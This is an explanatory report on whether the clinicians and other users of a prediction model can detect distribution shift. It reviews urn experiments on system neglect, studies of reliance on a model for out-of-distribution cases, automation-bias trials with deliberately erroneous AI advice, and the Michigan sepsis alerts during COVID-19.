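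An absurd output, such as a 1% risk of death for a patient in cardiac arrest, shows that the model is wrong about that patient. It is weaker evidence of a shift, because the model may always have failed on such cases. To find out, someone has to run the model on similar past cases.

### Why alert volume is easier to see

A rise in the number of alerts is much easier to notice than a rise in deaths among flagged patients. Suppose the doctor sees 200 patients a month and the model flags 20 of them, or 10%. If that share doubles to 20%, the formula gives 69 patients, as it did when the death rate doubled. But every patient now counts, flagged or not, so the doctor sees enough patients in about ten days and does not have to wait for outcomes. This helps explain how the Michigan nurses could notice the surge in sepsis alerts so soon.

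As the ward example showed, though, the number of alerts is a poor guide to whether the model is right. If nobody changes the model or its threshold, its alerts depend only on the inputs. A change in the share of patients it flags therefore shows only that the inputs have changed, either because the patients are different or because the hospital records them differently. Override rates add information about whether staff agreed with the alerts, but not about what happened to the patients.

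### What a lone user could detect

A single user's chance of detecting a shift depends on how large the change is, how soon the outcome is known, and whether treatment alters the outcome. Some of the shifts described earlier would be fairly easy to detect. On the hypothetical ward, concept shift cut the share of flagged patients who had a bacterial infection from 50% to 25%. A nurse who knew the old share and saw a reliable test result for each patient would need only 23 flagged patients to detect the drop, which would take about five weeks at 20 patients a month.

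| Change | Could a lone user detect it? |
|---|---|
| The record system sends impossible values | Yes, from one or two cases, if the user can see the inputs |
| A new disease appears | Yes, from one confirmed case, but not its effect on the model |
| The share of patients flagged doubles | Yes, in about ten days, but not whether the model is wrong |
| The share of flagged patients with an infection halves from 50% | Yes, in about five weeks, with prompt test results and a tally |
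| Deaths among flagged patients rise from 10% to 15% | Only with a tally kept for about a year |
| The same rise occurs in one-fifth of flagged patients | Only after more than five years, unless the user specializes in them |
| Defaults within a year rise from 10% to 15% | Only after about two years |
| Treatment offsets a rise in risk | No, not from outcomes alone |

Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, similarly see user reports as a stopgap for abrupt changes, such as a software update disconnecting an input, and rely on data monitoring for gradual ones, such as a slow change in how common an outcome is. Users can also notice when a model is still as accurate but has become less useful, for instance because a new ward routine makes its predictions arrive after the doctor has decided.

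## Experiments on whether people notice unfamiliar inputs and changed conditions

The calculations for a lone doctor assumed someone who keeps a tally and gives every patient exactly the right weight. Psychologists have tested how far people fall short of this by asking them to spot changes in simple random processes. Other researchers have given people a predictive model and then shown them cases unlike the ones used to build it. Most of the participants were students or online workers, so the results are better evidence about human judgment in general than about nurses or loan officers.

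### Spotting a change without a model

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, asked 40 people at the University of Chicago to watch a computer draw colored balls from one of two urns, one mostly red and the other mostly blue. Each trial started with the red urn, and before every draw the computer could switch permanently to the blue urn. After each of ten draws, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

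Versions of the task varied in *transition probability*, the chance of a switch before each draw, and *diagnosticity*, how strongly a ball's color indicates which urn it came from. The transition probability ranged from 2% to 20%. In the noisiest version, the red urn was 60% red and the blue urn 40% red, so a blue ball was 1.5 times as likely to come from the blue urn as from the red one. In the most precise version, the urns were 90% and 10% red, which raised the ratio to 9. Participants could see these percentages throughout. They earned more for accurate estimates, and after each trial they learned whether and when the switch had occurred.

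Bayes' theorem gives the correct answer. If p is the probability of a switch before the new draw, q the transition probability and d the diagnosticity, the odds after a blue ball are

d × (p + q(1 − p)) / ((1 − q)(1 − p)).

The fraction accounts for the chance that the computer has just switched. After a red ball, the formula divides by d instead of multiplying.

A blue ball on the first draw therefore raises the probability of a switch much more in some versions than in others. In the noisiest and most stable version, it raises the probability from zero to 3%, and a second blue ball raises it to 7%. In the most precise and least stable version, the first blue ball raises the probability to 69% and the second to 96%.

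Massey and Wu predicted that people would respond mainly to the balls and too little to the two numbers behind them, a tendency they call *system neglect*. Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, describe it as giving too much weight to signals and too little to the system that produces them. Someone who does this will be too slow to conclude that a change has happened when changes are frequent and signals precise, and too quick when changes are rare and signals noisy.

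The first experiment supports the prediction, though less simply than it appears from the headline figures. In the most precise and least stable version, a blue ball should have raised participants' estimates by a median of 23 percentage points but raised them by 12. In the noisiest and most stable version, it should have raised them by about 6 points but raised them by about 2. Participants thus reacted too little in both versions, and the shortfall was proportionally larger in the second. Better evidence comes from a formula that Massey and Wu fitted to all the answers, in which a weight of 1 is correct. The weight on the transition probability fell from 1.69 in the most stable versions to 0.50 in the least stable, and the weight on diagnosticity fell from 1.78 in the noisiest to 0.78 in the most precise.

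Massey and Wu isolated the effect more cleanly in a second experiment, with 32 undergraduates, by choosing sequences of balls that called for nearly the same answer in different systems. For example, the probability of a switch is 41% both after three red balls followed by three blue ones in a noisy, stable system and after the sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red in a precise, unstable system. Participants tended to overestimate the probability in systems like the first, where the balls themselves suggested a change, and underestimate it in systems like the second, where the evidence was mostly in the numbers on the screen. For 29 of the 32 participants, most comparisons between systems went in the predicted direction.

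In a third experiment, 50 students earned nine cents each time they correctly predicted the color of the next ball. The best strategy is to predict blue as soon as the blue urn is the more likely source. In the noisiest and most stable version, participants first predicted blue when the probability that the balls were coming from the blue urn averaged 11%. In the most precise and least stable version, they first predicted blue when that probability averaged 90%.

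These two averages exaggerate the bias somewhat. When signals are precise, the probability moves in jumps. One blue ball at the start raises it from 20% to 75%, so even a perfect observer would begin well above 50%. When signals are noisy, a few random early guesses of blue pull the average down. But participants also changed their predictions more often than the best strategy required (16.1% of the time, compared with 11.3%), and they were right 64% of the time when they could have reached 69%.

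Most professionals who use a predictive model work in conditions near the noisy, stable end of this range. For the doctor who watched for a rise in deaths from 10% to 15%, each death multiplied the odds of a shift by 1.5, as each blue ball did in the noisiest version. Harmful shifts are also presumably rare. System neglect predicts that this doctor will mistake a run of bad luck for a shift. That error does the most harm if the doctor then starts to override the model.

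*Demand Forecasting Behavior* (Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, 2011) reports a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment where people predicted the next value in a series from its past values. They overreacted to their forecast errors when the series was relatively stable and underreacted when it was relatively unstable, and the bias hurt their performance more in the stable series. By analogy, an analyst who adjusts a bank's loss forecast after every surprise may do the most harm in ordinary years, when the forecast needs no correction.

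People can also judge the probability of a change correctly and still act too early or too late. *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts* (Seifert, Ulu and Guha, 2023) therefore combines system neglect with attitudes to risk to explain how people set prices when a shift is impending. A cautious risk manager and a bold one might agree on a 30% chance of a recession and still choose very different overlays.

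The urn experiments do not test whether people would look for a change unprompted. Participants knew that a switch was possible and what it would look like, and they had to give an estimate after every ball. Nobody asks a nurse after each patient whether the sepsis model has deteriorated. She might therefore go for months without considering the question, then overreact to a run of false alerts once she does.

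### Relying on a model for unfamiliar cases

The results of two experiments seem to conflict on how people respond when a model is given out-of-distribution cases. According to later authors, *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) found that people relied on a model more for such cases, although the model was worse at them. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) found that people agreed with the model less often in two of the three tasks tested.

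Liu and colleagues created the unfamiliar cases by withholding part of each dataset from the model. The first task was to predict whether a defendant released before trial would miss a court date or be rearrested. They trained the model only on defendants aged 25 and over, so younger ones were out of distribution. The second task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the age cutoff was 26. The third was to read a short online biography and pick the person's profession from five options, such as surgeon, physician and teacher. For this task, they trained the model only on biographies of at least 281 characters.

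For each task, the researchers recruited 1,296 online workers and randomly assigned them to six groups of 216. One group worked without help from the model. Two saw its predictions and explanations only during training, and three also saw its predictions while making their decisions. Each participant judged ten in-distribution and ten out-of-distribution cases.

| Task | People alone, in distribution | Model alone, in distribution | People alone, out of distribution | Model alone, out of distribution |
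|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

For in-distribution cases, the model alone was more accurate than every group of participants in all three tasks. For out-of-distribution cases, the gap narrowed, and in the two tasks about defendants it nearly disappeared. A few groups did slightly better than the model, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In the profession task, the model was still significantly more accurate than every group.

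A narrower gap could mean only that the model got worse while people behaved much as before. To check whether people also behaved differently, Liu and colleagues measured how often participants gave the same answer as the model. In the pretrial task, agreement was about ten percentage points lower for the younger defendants. Participants also agreed less often with the predictions that were wrong, which is what a human safeguard should do. The reoffending task gave similar but weaker results. In the profession task, agreement was less than four points higher for the unfamiliar, shorter biographies.

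In the pretrial task, agreement with wrong predictions also fell in the group that never saw the model's predictions. Those participants could not have noticed the model failing, so the drop doesn't by itself show that people can tell when a model is unreliable, even for defendants. Their own guesses must have differed from the model's errors more often for young defendants than for older ones. Participants who did see the predictions also agreed less often with the correct ones when the defendants were young, so they were not just picking out the mistakes.

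On the unfamiliar pretrial cases, the three groups that saw the model's predictions while deciding agreed with wrong ones significantly more often than the group that did not see them. The same was true of the short biographies. Seeing the predictions pulled people toward the model's errors even where it was least reliable. This counts against the premise that a failing model will conflict with its user's judgment, because seeing the output removes some of that conflict.

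In the profession task, participants who saw the model's predictions were generally more accurate than those who did not, even on the short biographies, because the model was still right more often than people were on their own. In the tasks about defendants, seeing the predictions made no significant difference to accuracy. So relying more on a model in unfamiliar cases may be sensible if the person's own judgment has worsened even more than the model's. Researchers can't tell whether someone relies on a model too much without knowing how well that person would do alone.

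One way to reconcile the two experiments is that people may rely on a model when a case is hard for them too, and trust themselves when they feel they understand it. Liu and colleagues suggest that readers turned to the model for short biographies because these contained too little text for them to be sure. That cannot be the whole explanation, because people working alone were more accurate on the short biographies than on the long ones, though they may not have felt more accurate. A young defendant, by contrast, is unlike the cases the model was trained on but familiar to anyone who has met plenty of 20-year-olds. An experiment could therefore find more or less reliance on the model, depending on whether participants also find its unfamiliar cases hard.

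Agreement with a model doesn't reliably measure trust in it, because people who would have reached the same answer on their own also count as agreeing. If people and the model make the same mistakes on unfamiliar cases, agreement will rise without any increase in trust. Agreement can also fall without any loss of trust, as it did in the pretrial task among people who worked without the model.

Knowing a model's past accuracy also doesn't help much. As *To Err Is AI!* (2024) points out, people need to judge when to rely on a model in untested contexts, and a score measured on one set of cases may not hold for another. A user who knew that the pretrial model was right 68% of the time would have overestimated its accuracy for young defendants by 13 percentage points.

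Liu and colleagues hoped that better explanations would help people find the model's errors. Some participants could change a defendant's age or record and see how the prediction changed. In the tasks about defendants, these participants were more likely than people with ordinary explanations to call the assistance useful, but they were no more accurate and agreed with wrong predictions at least as often.

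An earlier pilot study with 15 participants suggests one reason. People tended to reject predictions when the explanation clashed with their intuitions. One participant did not understand why the model treated a violent offense as a sign that a defendant would comply with the terms of release, and thought it should be the opposite. Liu and colleagues speculate that people facing serious charges may behave more carefully because the consequences are worse. An explanation lets users check whether a pattern seems plausible, but not whether it is correct or still holds after a shift.

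### Warnings on unfamiliar cases

Software can flag unfamiliar cases for people who struggle to recognize them. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues (2024) studied people who could adjust a model's numerical predictions. Ideally, people would adjust predictions slightly for cases like those in the training data and more for outliers, where the model is more likely to be wrong.

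Suppose a model underestimates hospital stays by one day for ordinary patients and by seven days for patients with a disease absent from its training data. Someone who adds four days to every prediction will be three days off each time, too high for the first group and too low for the second. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues call this *naïve adjusting*, and they found it in their first online experiment. Participants who saw a mix of ordinary cases and outliers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than participants who saw only one kind.

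The comparison suggests that people can cope better with a complete change than with a partial one. If every patient has the new disease, staff can get used to making one adjustment, but their task is much harder when the ward also admits its usual patients, because they have to keep two adjustments apart.

In the second experiment, warning participants when a case had values outside the usual range reduced their distance from the best prediction by an average of 35%. Telling them when a case was typical (an "endorsement") reduced it by 28%, and using both messages reduced it by 49%. But if these participants started out as badly as those in the first experiment, both messages together would still leave them 24% to 41% further off than people who faced only one kind of case.

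A third experiment found that the messages also worked when some cases were just outside the range of the training data, such as a 24-year-old defendant when the model was trained on people aged 25 and over. This result is useful because real shifts often produce many such borderline cases.

Park and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, measured how far each case lay from a health model's training data and converted that distance into a confidence score for the user. In their user study, participants trusted results with a high score when making a medical decision and disregarded results with a low one. This shows that people can understand such a score and are willing to use it, but not that their decisions became more accurate. That depends on whether low scores identify the cases where the model is wrong.

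*Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) found, in an experiment with 175 adults, that participants trusted wrong recommendations even when they had information that the system was not confident. High prior knowledge of machine learning did not protect them. All four kinds of information tested about the system made people trust its recommendations more. A message such as "this patient is older than any in the training data" may be more useful because it gives the user something to reason about, whereas low confidence alone does not show what is wrong or what to do instead.

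Warnings of this kind also detect only shifts that make a single case's inputs look unusual compared with the training data. On the hypothetical ward, concept shift left high readings as common as before, so the software would not issue a warning. Worse, any endorsement the nurse saw would mark the patient as typical just when the model's estimate had become far too high. Loan applicants in a recession could look just as typical.

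Prevalence shift is similarly hard to detect because it brings in no new kinds of patient. A hospital that displayed warnings would still have to compare predicted risks with outcomes. It would also be wise to have its endorsements state only that the inputs are familiar, since the prediction could still be wrong.

### From lay participants to professionals

Professionals can be expected to catch a model's mistakes mainly because they have information the model lacks. Liu and colleagues' tasks removed that advantage. In the two tasks about defendants, participants saw only the seven attributes that the model used. An experienced pretrial officer might also know that a defendant has just found work, or that the court has started to send text-message reminders. The experiment can show that people are poor at finding a model's errors from the model's own inputs, but it provides little evidence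 about people with a second source of information.

The online workers also had little skill at the task. Without help they were right about 60% of the time on in-distribution defendants, where guessing would have given 50%, and Liu and colleagues accept that the workers do not represent judges. Professionals with more confidence in their own judgment might resist a model's predictions more firmly, whether those predictions are wrong or right. Only experiments with clinicians or other trained users can show how much a model's output influences them.

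The urn results are harder to dismiss in this way. The students in the first experiment were comfortable with probability and had taken a median of three courses in mathematics or statistics. They were shown the transition probability and the diagnosticity, had a financial incentive to be accurate, and got feedback after every trial. System neglect weakened somewhat after the first few trials but persisted through all 18. A doctor or loan officer must make the same kind of judgment without knowing either number, and often without learning whether a shift occurred. Medical training might help a doctor interpret an individual patient, but it gives no obvious advantage in judging whether a run of five surprising patients is a coincidence. Professional knowledge should matter more when staff learn of a change directly, as with the new troponin test, a situation the urn task doesn't include.

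Unfamiliar cases are also more common in laboratory experiments than in practice. Half of the cases in Liu and colleagues' experiment were out of distribution, and participants judged all 20 in a single sitting. A radiologist may read hundreds of ordinary scans between two that the model cannot handle, and so has time to get used to the model being right.

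## Experiments that give clinicians a systematically wrong model

After a shift, a model's errors usually follow a pattern. For example, it may overestimate risk for one kind of patient and perform about as well as before on everyone else. Researchers can imitate this by adding systematic errors to a model's output, then measure whether clinicians follow them. These trials test the premise that a failing model's output will conflict with professional judgment. Their participants are practicing clinicians, unlike most participants in the experiments above.

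*Automation bias* is the tendency to favor a suggestion because it comes from an automated system. Most of these trials measure it as the drop in accuracy when the suggestion is wrong.

### A biased model for respiratory failure

In a 2023 trial published in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked clinicians to find the cause of acute respiratory failure, in which a patient suddenly cannot breathe well enough. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have more than one.

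According to The Hospitalist, a US publication for hospital doctors, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 states took part. Each read nine vignettes (short case descriptions with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray) and judged all three diagnoses for each patient. The first two vignettes had no model predictions and served as a baseline. The next six included a model's predictions, and the last included a hypothetical colleague's opinion. About half the participants also saw an explanation of each prediction.

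In three of the six vignettes with a model, the predictions came from a standard model, and in the other three, the model followed a fixed rule for one of the diagnoses. The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists a different rule for each of three groups of participants: the model always rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over, heart failure as likely in patients with a body mass index of at least 30, or COPD as likely if the X-ray had gone through a certain image filter. The last rule resembles what can happen when a hospital changes its scanners.

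| Predictions shown | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The biased model hurt clinicians' diagnoses about four times as much as the standard model helped them. Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judged not to have it. This is consistent with the biased model's rules, which could only add false diagnoses.

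These figures also roughly indicate how widespread a fault must be before clinicians would do better without the model. Without explanations, the gains and losses balance when the biased predictions affect about 20% of patients (2.9 divided by the sum of 2.9 and 11.3). A shift confined to a small group could therefore harm that group badly while the hospital's average accuracy stayed higher than its clinicians would achieve alone.

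### Explanations as an aid to detection

The explanations were heatmaps that marked the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction. For the biased models, they marked irrelevant features. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice the irrelevant features and stop relying on the model. But Healthcare Dive reported that the explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, and the difference was not statistically significant.

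A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but the clinician still has to work out why they did and whether that matters. Someone who sees a highlighted shoulder may conclude that the model is wrong, that the heatmap is imprecise, or that the model has detected something people miss.

The trial was also a favorable test for explanations, because the explanations showed the planted fault. Many shifts would not be visible in this way. In the earlier example of chest X-rays and COVID-19, a model that still called patchy opacities bacterial pneumonia would have highlighted the same area of lung as before, and the heatmap would have looked sensible.

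These heatmaps were specific to the image models of the time, but other explanations have done little better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* cites a study of a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from such studies that explanations change how much weight clinicians give to advice but do not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

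### When the errors are the model's own

A fixed rule such as "everyone over 80 has pneumonia" is cruder than most real faults. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) instead used mistakes that a trained model had made. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients with respiratory failure, based on 45 real cases. The model used chest X-rays, laboratory results, vital signs and demographic data. The clinicians also had each patient's history, current medications and physical examination findings.

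When the model's prediction about a diagnosis was wrong, clinicians without a model chose the right treatment 62% of the time. Those who saw the wrong prediction did so 50% of the time, even though they had information that the model lacked. They gave more unnecessary treatment (55% of the patients who did not need it, compared with 40%) and missed more necessary treatment (41%, compared with 31%).

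Another group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. This imitates software that withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong, for instance on out-of-distribution cases. Accuracy was 55%, and unnecessary treatment returned to its old level, but clinicians still missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some participants took the message to mean that the patient did not have the disease, although everyone in that group had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, an advantage that software in a hospital could not have.

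### Radiologists at three levels of experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. This is a small-scale version of what users experience in a distribution shift, since the suggestions began to fail after the radiologists had come to trust them.

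| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody read the images without a suggestion, so the size of each drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. Some of the 12 images may have been difficult anyway, and choosing a neighboring category counted as an error. The comparison between groups is more informative. All three were almost equally accurate with correct suggestions, but their accuracy differed much more when the suggestions were wrong. A department that judged its readers only while the system was working well would have had little idea who could catch the system's mistakes.

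Even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, possibly in part because a suggestion affects where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the median reader found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at those cases less often and for less time.

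### Erroneous advice from language models

Newer trials test chatbots, which can give a diagnosis and a fluent argument for it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on large language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, along with ordinary reference sources. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify*, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

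Blinded reviewers scored the diagnoses each physician considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the gap was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. For the top diagnosis alone, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

Both gaps understate the effect of an error, because they average over all six vignettes and the two groups received equally sound advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the flawed vignettes was about 28 points for the overall score and 37 for the top diagnosis. Consulting the model was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did so. The course clearly did not remove the bias. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

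*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of 72 physicians with similar training. It used the newer ChatGPT-5.1 and again planted errors in three of six vignettes. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), warnings also helped lay people resist a systematic error, but participants with AI support still made more mistakes than those without it.

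The traffic light worked because the other models did not share the planted error, but in a real shift they might. Four language models trained on texts written before a new disease appeared could all agree on the same wrong diagnosis, and the light would be green.

Doctors did better in a recent experiment by Xu and colleagues, who tested nearly 800 people, from lay participants to primary care physicians, with an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when the advice was wrong, while lay participants' fell by about 21%. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. But physicians also deferred more if they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

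### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, directly measured how often doctors kept a correct answer. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw a language model's answer with links to its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. The researchers did not plant the model's errors. Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

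There were 48 decisions in which the physician had been right and the model was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them, or 64.6%. Nearly all the failures came where a source seemed to back the model:

| Physician's view of the sources | Correct answers kept against wrong advice |
|---|---|
| None supported the model's answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

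The numbers are small, and questions on which a wrong answer looks well supported may be harder in other ways. But the physicians checked the evidence and mostly acted on what they found, rather than simply deferring to the model. This is sensible in ordinary conditions, and the model's answers were right more often when a source supported them. After a concept shift, however, the older literature may support the outdated answer, which would give a physician who checked the sources carefully more reason to accept the error.

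### Who resisted, and under what conditions

The trials compare wrong advice with different things, so their results can't be ranked against each other.

| Task | Source of the errors | Comparison | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure (2023) | Planted rule | No model | 73% | 62%, or 64% with explanations |
| Respiratory failure (2025) | The model's own | No model | 62% | 50% |
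| Mammograms | Planted | Correct suggestions | 80% to 82% | 20% to 46% |
| Six vignettes with ChatGPT-4o | Planted in three | Error-free advice | 91% for the top diagnosis | 76%, over all six vignettes |
| Dermatology questions | The model's own | Physician's first answer, if correct | 100% | 65% |

In all five trials, clinicians caught some of the errors, but the wrong advice made them less accurate on average. Experience seems to help, as it did among the radiologists and in Xu's comparison of physicians with students. In Jabbour's 2025 trial, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians. Accuracy fell by 9 points among participants who had used decision-support software before and by 12 points among the others. The researchers did not test these subgroup differences for significance. A hospital's chance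 of catching a fault may therefore depend on which clinicians are on duty.

Forming an independent judgment first also seems to help. The physicians in Chanda's experiment had committed to an answer before they saw the model's, which may be part of why they kept about two-thirds of their correct answers. A hospital could copy this for scans by hiding the model's output until the radiologist has written a first reading. This is harder for a sepsis alert, because the alert is often what makes the nurse think about sepsis.

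The amount of harm also depends on how often the model errs. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial without planted errors, in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). Only 12 readings (0.2%) met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error, or one for every ten wrong predictions. If a shift made the model wrong in 30% of readings and one in ten errors still led to such harm, it would affect 3% of readings.

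### From vignettes to a hospital ward

None of these trials gave clinicians patients from outside the range of the model's training data. Chanda and colleagues came closest, with questions drawn from case reports published after their language models' training had ended, but only the models answered them. The model they later showed to physicians got 51% of these questions right unaided and 62% when it could search for sources. The trials therefore show how clinicians respond to wrong output about patients whose conditions they could recognize. With a new disease, clinicians' own judgment would also be less reliable, and they would probably resist the model less.

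Other features of the trials may make clinicians look worse than they are. A doctor on a ward can re-examine the patient, order another test, ask a colleague, or wait to see whether the antibiotics work, none of which is possible in a vignette. Jabbour and colleagues note that clinicians may feel more pressure to be accurate with real patients, which might change how much they rely on a model.

Participants in the 2023 trial also had little chance to discover a pattern, since each saw the biased model only three times. Suppose a sound model would rate pneumonia as likely in 40% of patients over 80. It would do so for three such patients in a row 6% of the time, so even an alert participant could not have been sure that something was wrong. A ward doctor might well see six in a row, which would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. But the doctor would have to think of checking age, and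 someone who watched 20 characteristics in this way would have a 73% chance of seeing at least one coincidental run of three and an 8% chance of seeing at least one run of six.

More exposure does not always make people more alert. In *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021), medical experts' confidence averaged 78% over the first five questions, fell to 56% when the classifier made an error on the sixth, and recovered only to 64% over the last four. So a single error can put experts on their guard. But participants in the study also tended to adapt to wrong suggestions that kept recurring, and a model produces recurring errors under distribution shift.

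Some features of the trials probably make clinicians look better than they are. Participants know that researchers will examine their answers, and a doctor who has just taken a course on evaluating AI output may suspect what the study is about. The physicians in Qazi's study had more than 12 minutes per case and no other patients waiting. Wrong advice was also far more common than in ordinary use, as it was in the lay experiments. Suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later mammograms, and advice was flawed in half of Qazi's vignettes.

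The trials also score individual diagnoses, so they don't show whether participants realized that the model itself was faulty. A radiologist who rejects a wrong suggestion may attribute the error to a difficult image and trust the model's next suggestion.

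## Clinical prediction models during the COVID-19 pandemic

In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 changed hospitals' patient populations within weeks while their prediction models kept running. Unlike the researchers in the trials above, hospitals did not know which of the models' outputs were wrong. Much of the evidence on how those models performed comes from researchers who reviewed the records later, but front-line staff at the University of Michigan raised a concern at the time.

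### The Michigan pause

The University of Michigan's hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used product of the record-software company Epic Systems. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 for the risk of developing sepsis in the next six hours, and the hospital's wards used an alert threshold of 6. After the first COVID-19 admission, nurses reported that alerts had risen to a level that felt "untenable", according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after that admission.

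Karandeep Singh, who chaired the hospital's committee on clinical AI, later worked with Wong and colleagues to measure alert volume, mainly because of what the nurses had reported. They applied Michigan's threshold to all 24 hospitals in four health systems and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
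| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. If every alert came during her shift, a nurse with five patients would have gone from about 0.45 alerts a shift to 1.05.

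By the formula used earlier for a doctor's flagged patients, she would need 46 patient-days to detect this change, or nine to ten shifts over two to three weeks. A head nurse who heard about every alert on a 30-bed ward would need less than two days. Both figures are too low, because a patient who sets off an alert one day is likely to set off another the next. Still, the timing of the nurses' reports is roughly what we would expect if they were responding only to the number of alerts.

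Nurses at other hospitals may have had less to report. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at the larger hospitals but varied much more at the smaller ones.

### Whether the alerts were wrong

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues call the Michigan alerts "spurious". Singh co-wrote both this letter and the later 24-hospital study. The study's conclusions are more cautious because it did not measure accuracy and because cancelled surgeries had left the hospitals with sicker patients.

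Based on the figures in the table, the cancelled surgery could explain a little under half of the rise from 9% to 21%. If none of the 3,525 patients missing from the daily census would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the rate to 14%. The rest of the rise came from 410 additional alerts a day, which means that the model scored more of the patients now in hospital as sick.

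Wong and colleagues cite evidence that more than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. A sepsis alert could correctly identify such a patient as in danger and still be of little use, because many hospitals had designed their response to these alerts around bacterial infection, and antibiotics do not treat a virus.

Suppose instead that the model had become less accurate. If one alert in five was correct before the pandemic and all 410 extra alerts were false, the share of correct alerts would fall to about one in seven. A nurse who learned the outcome of every alert would need 251 alerts, or about 240 shifts, to detect that decline. That would take her more than a year, although she would notice the extra workload within weeks. A separate evaluation had also found the model weak on patients from before the pandemic,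 so a run of false alerts in April 2020 would not by itself have been evidence of distribution shift.

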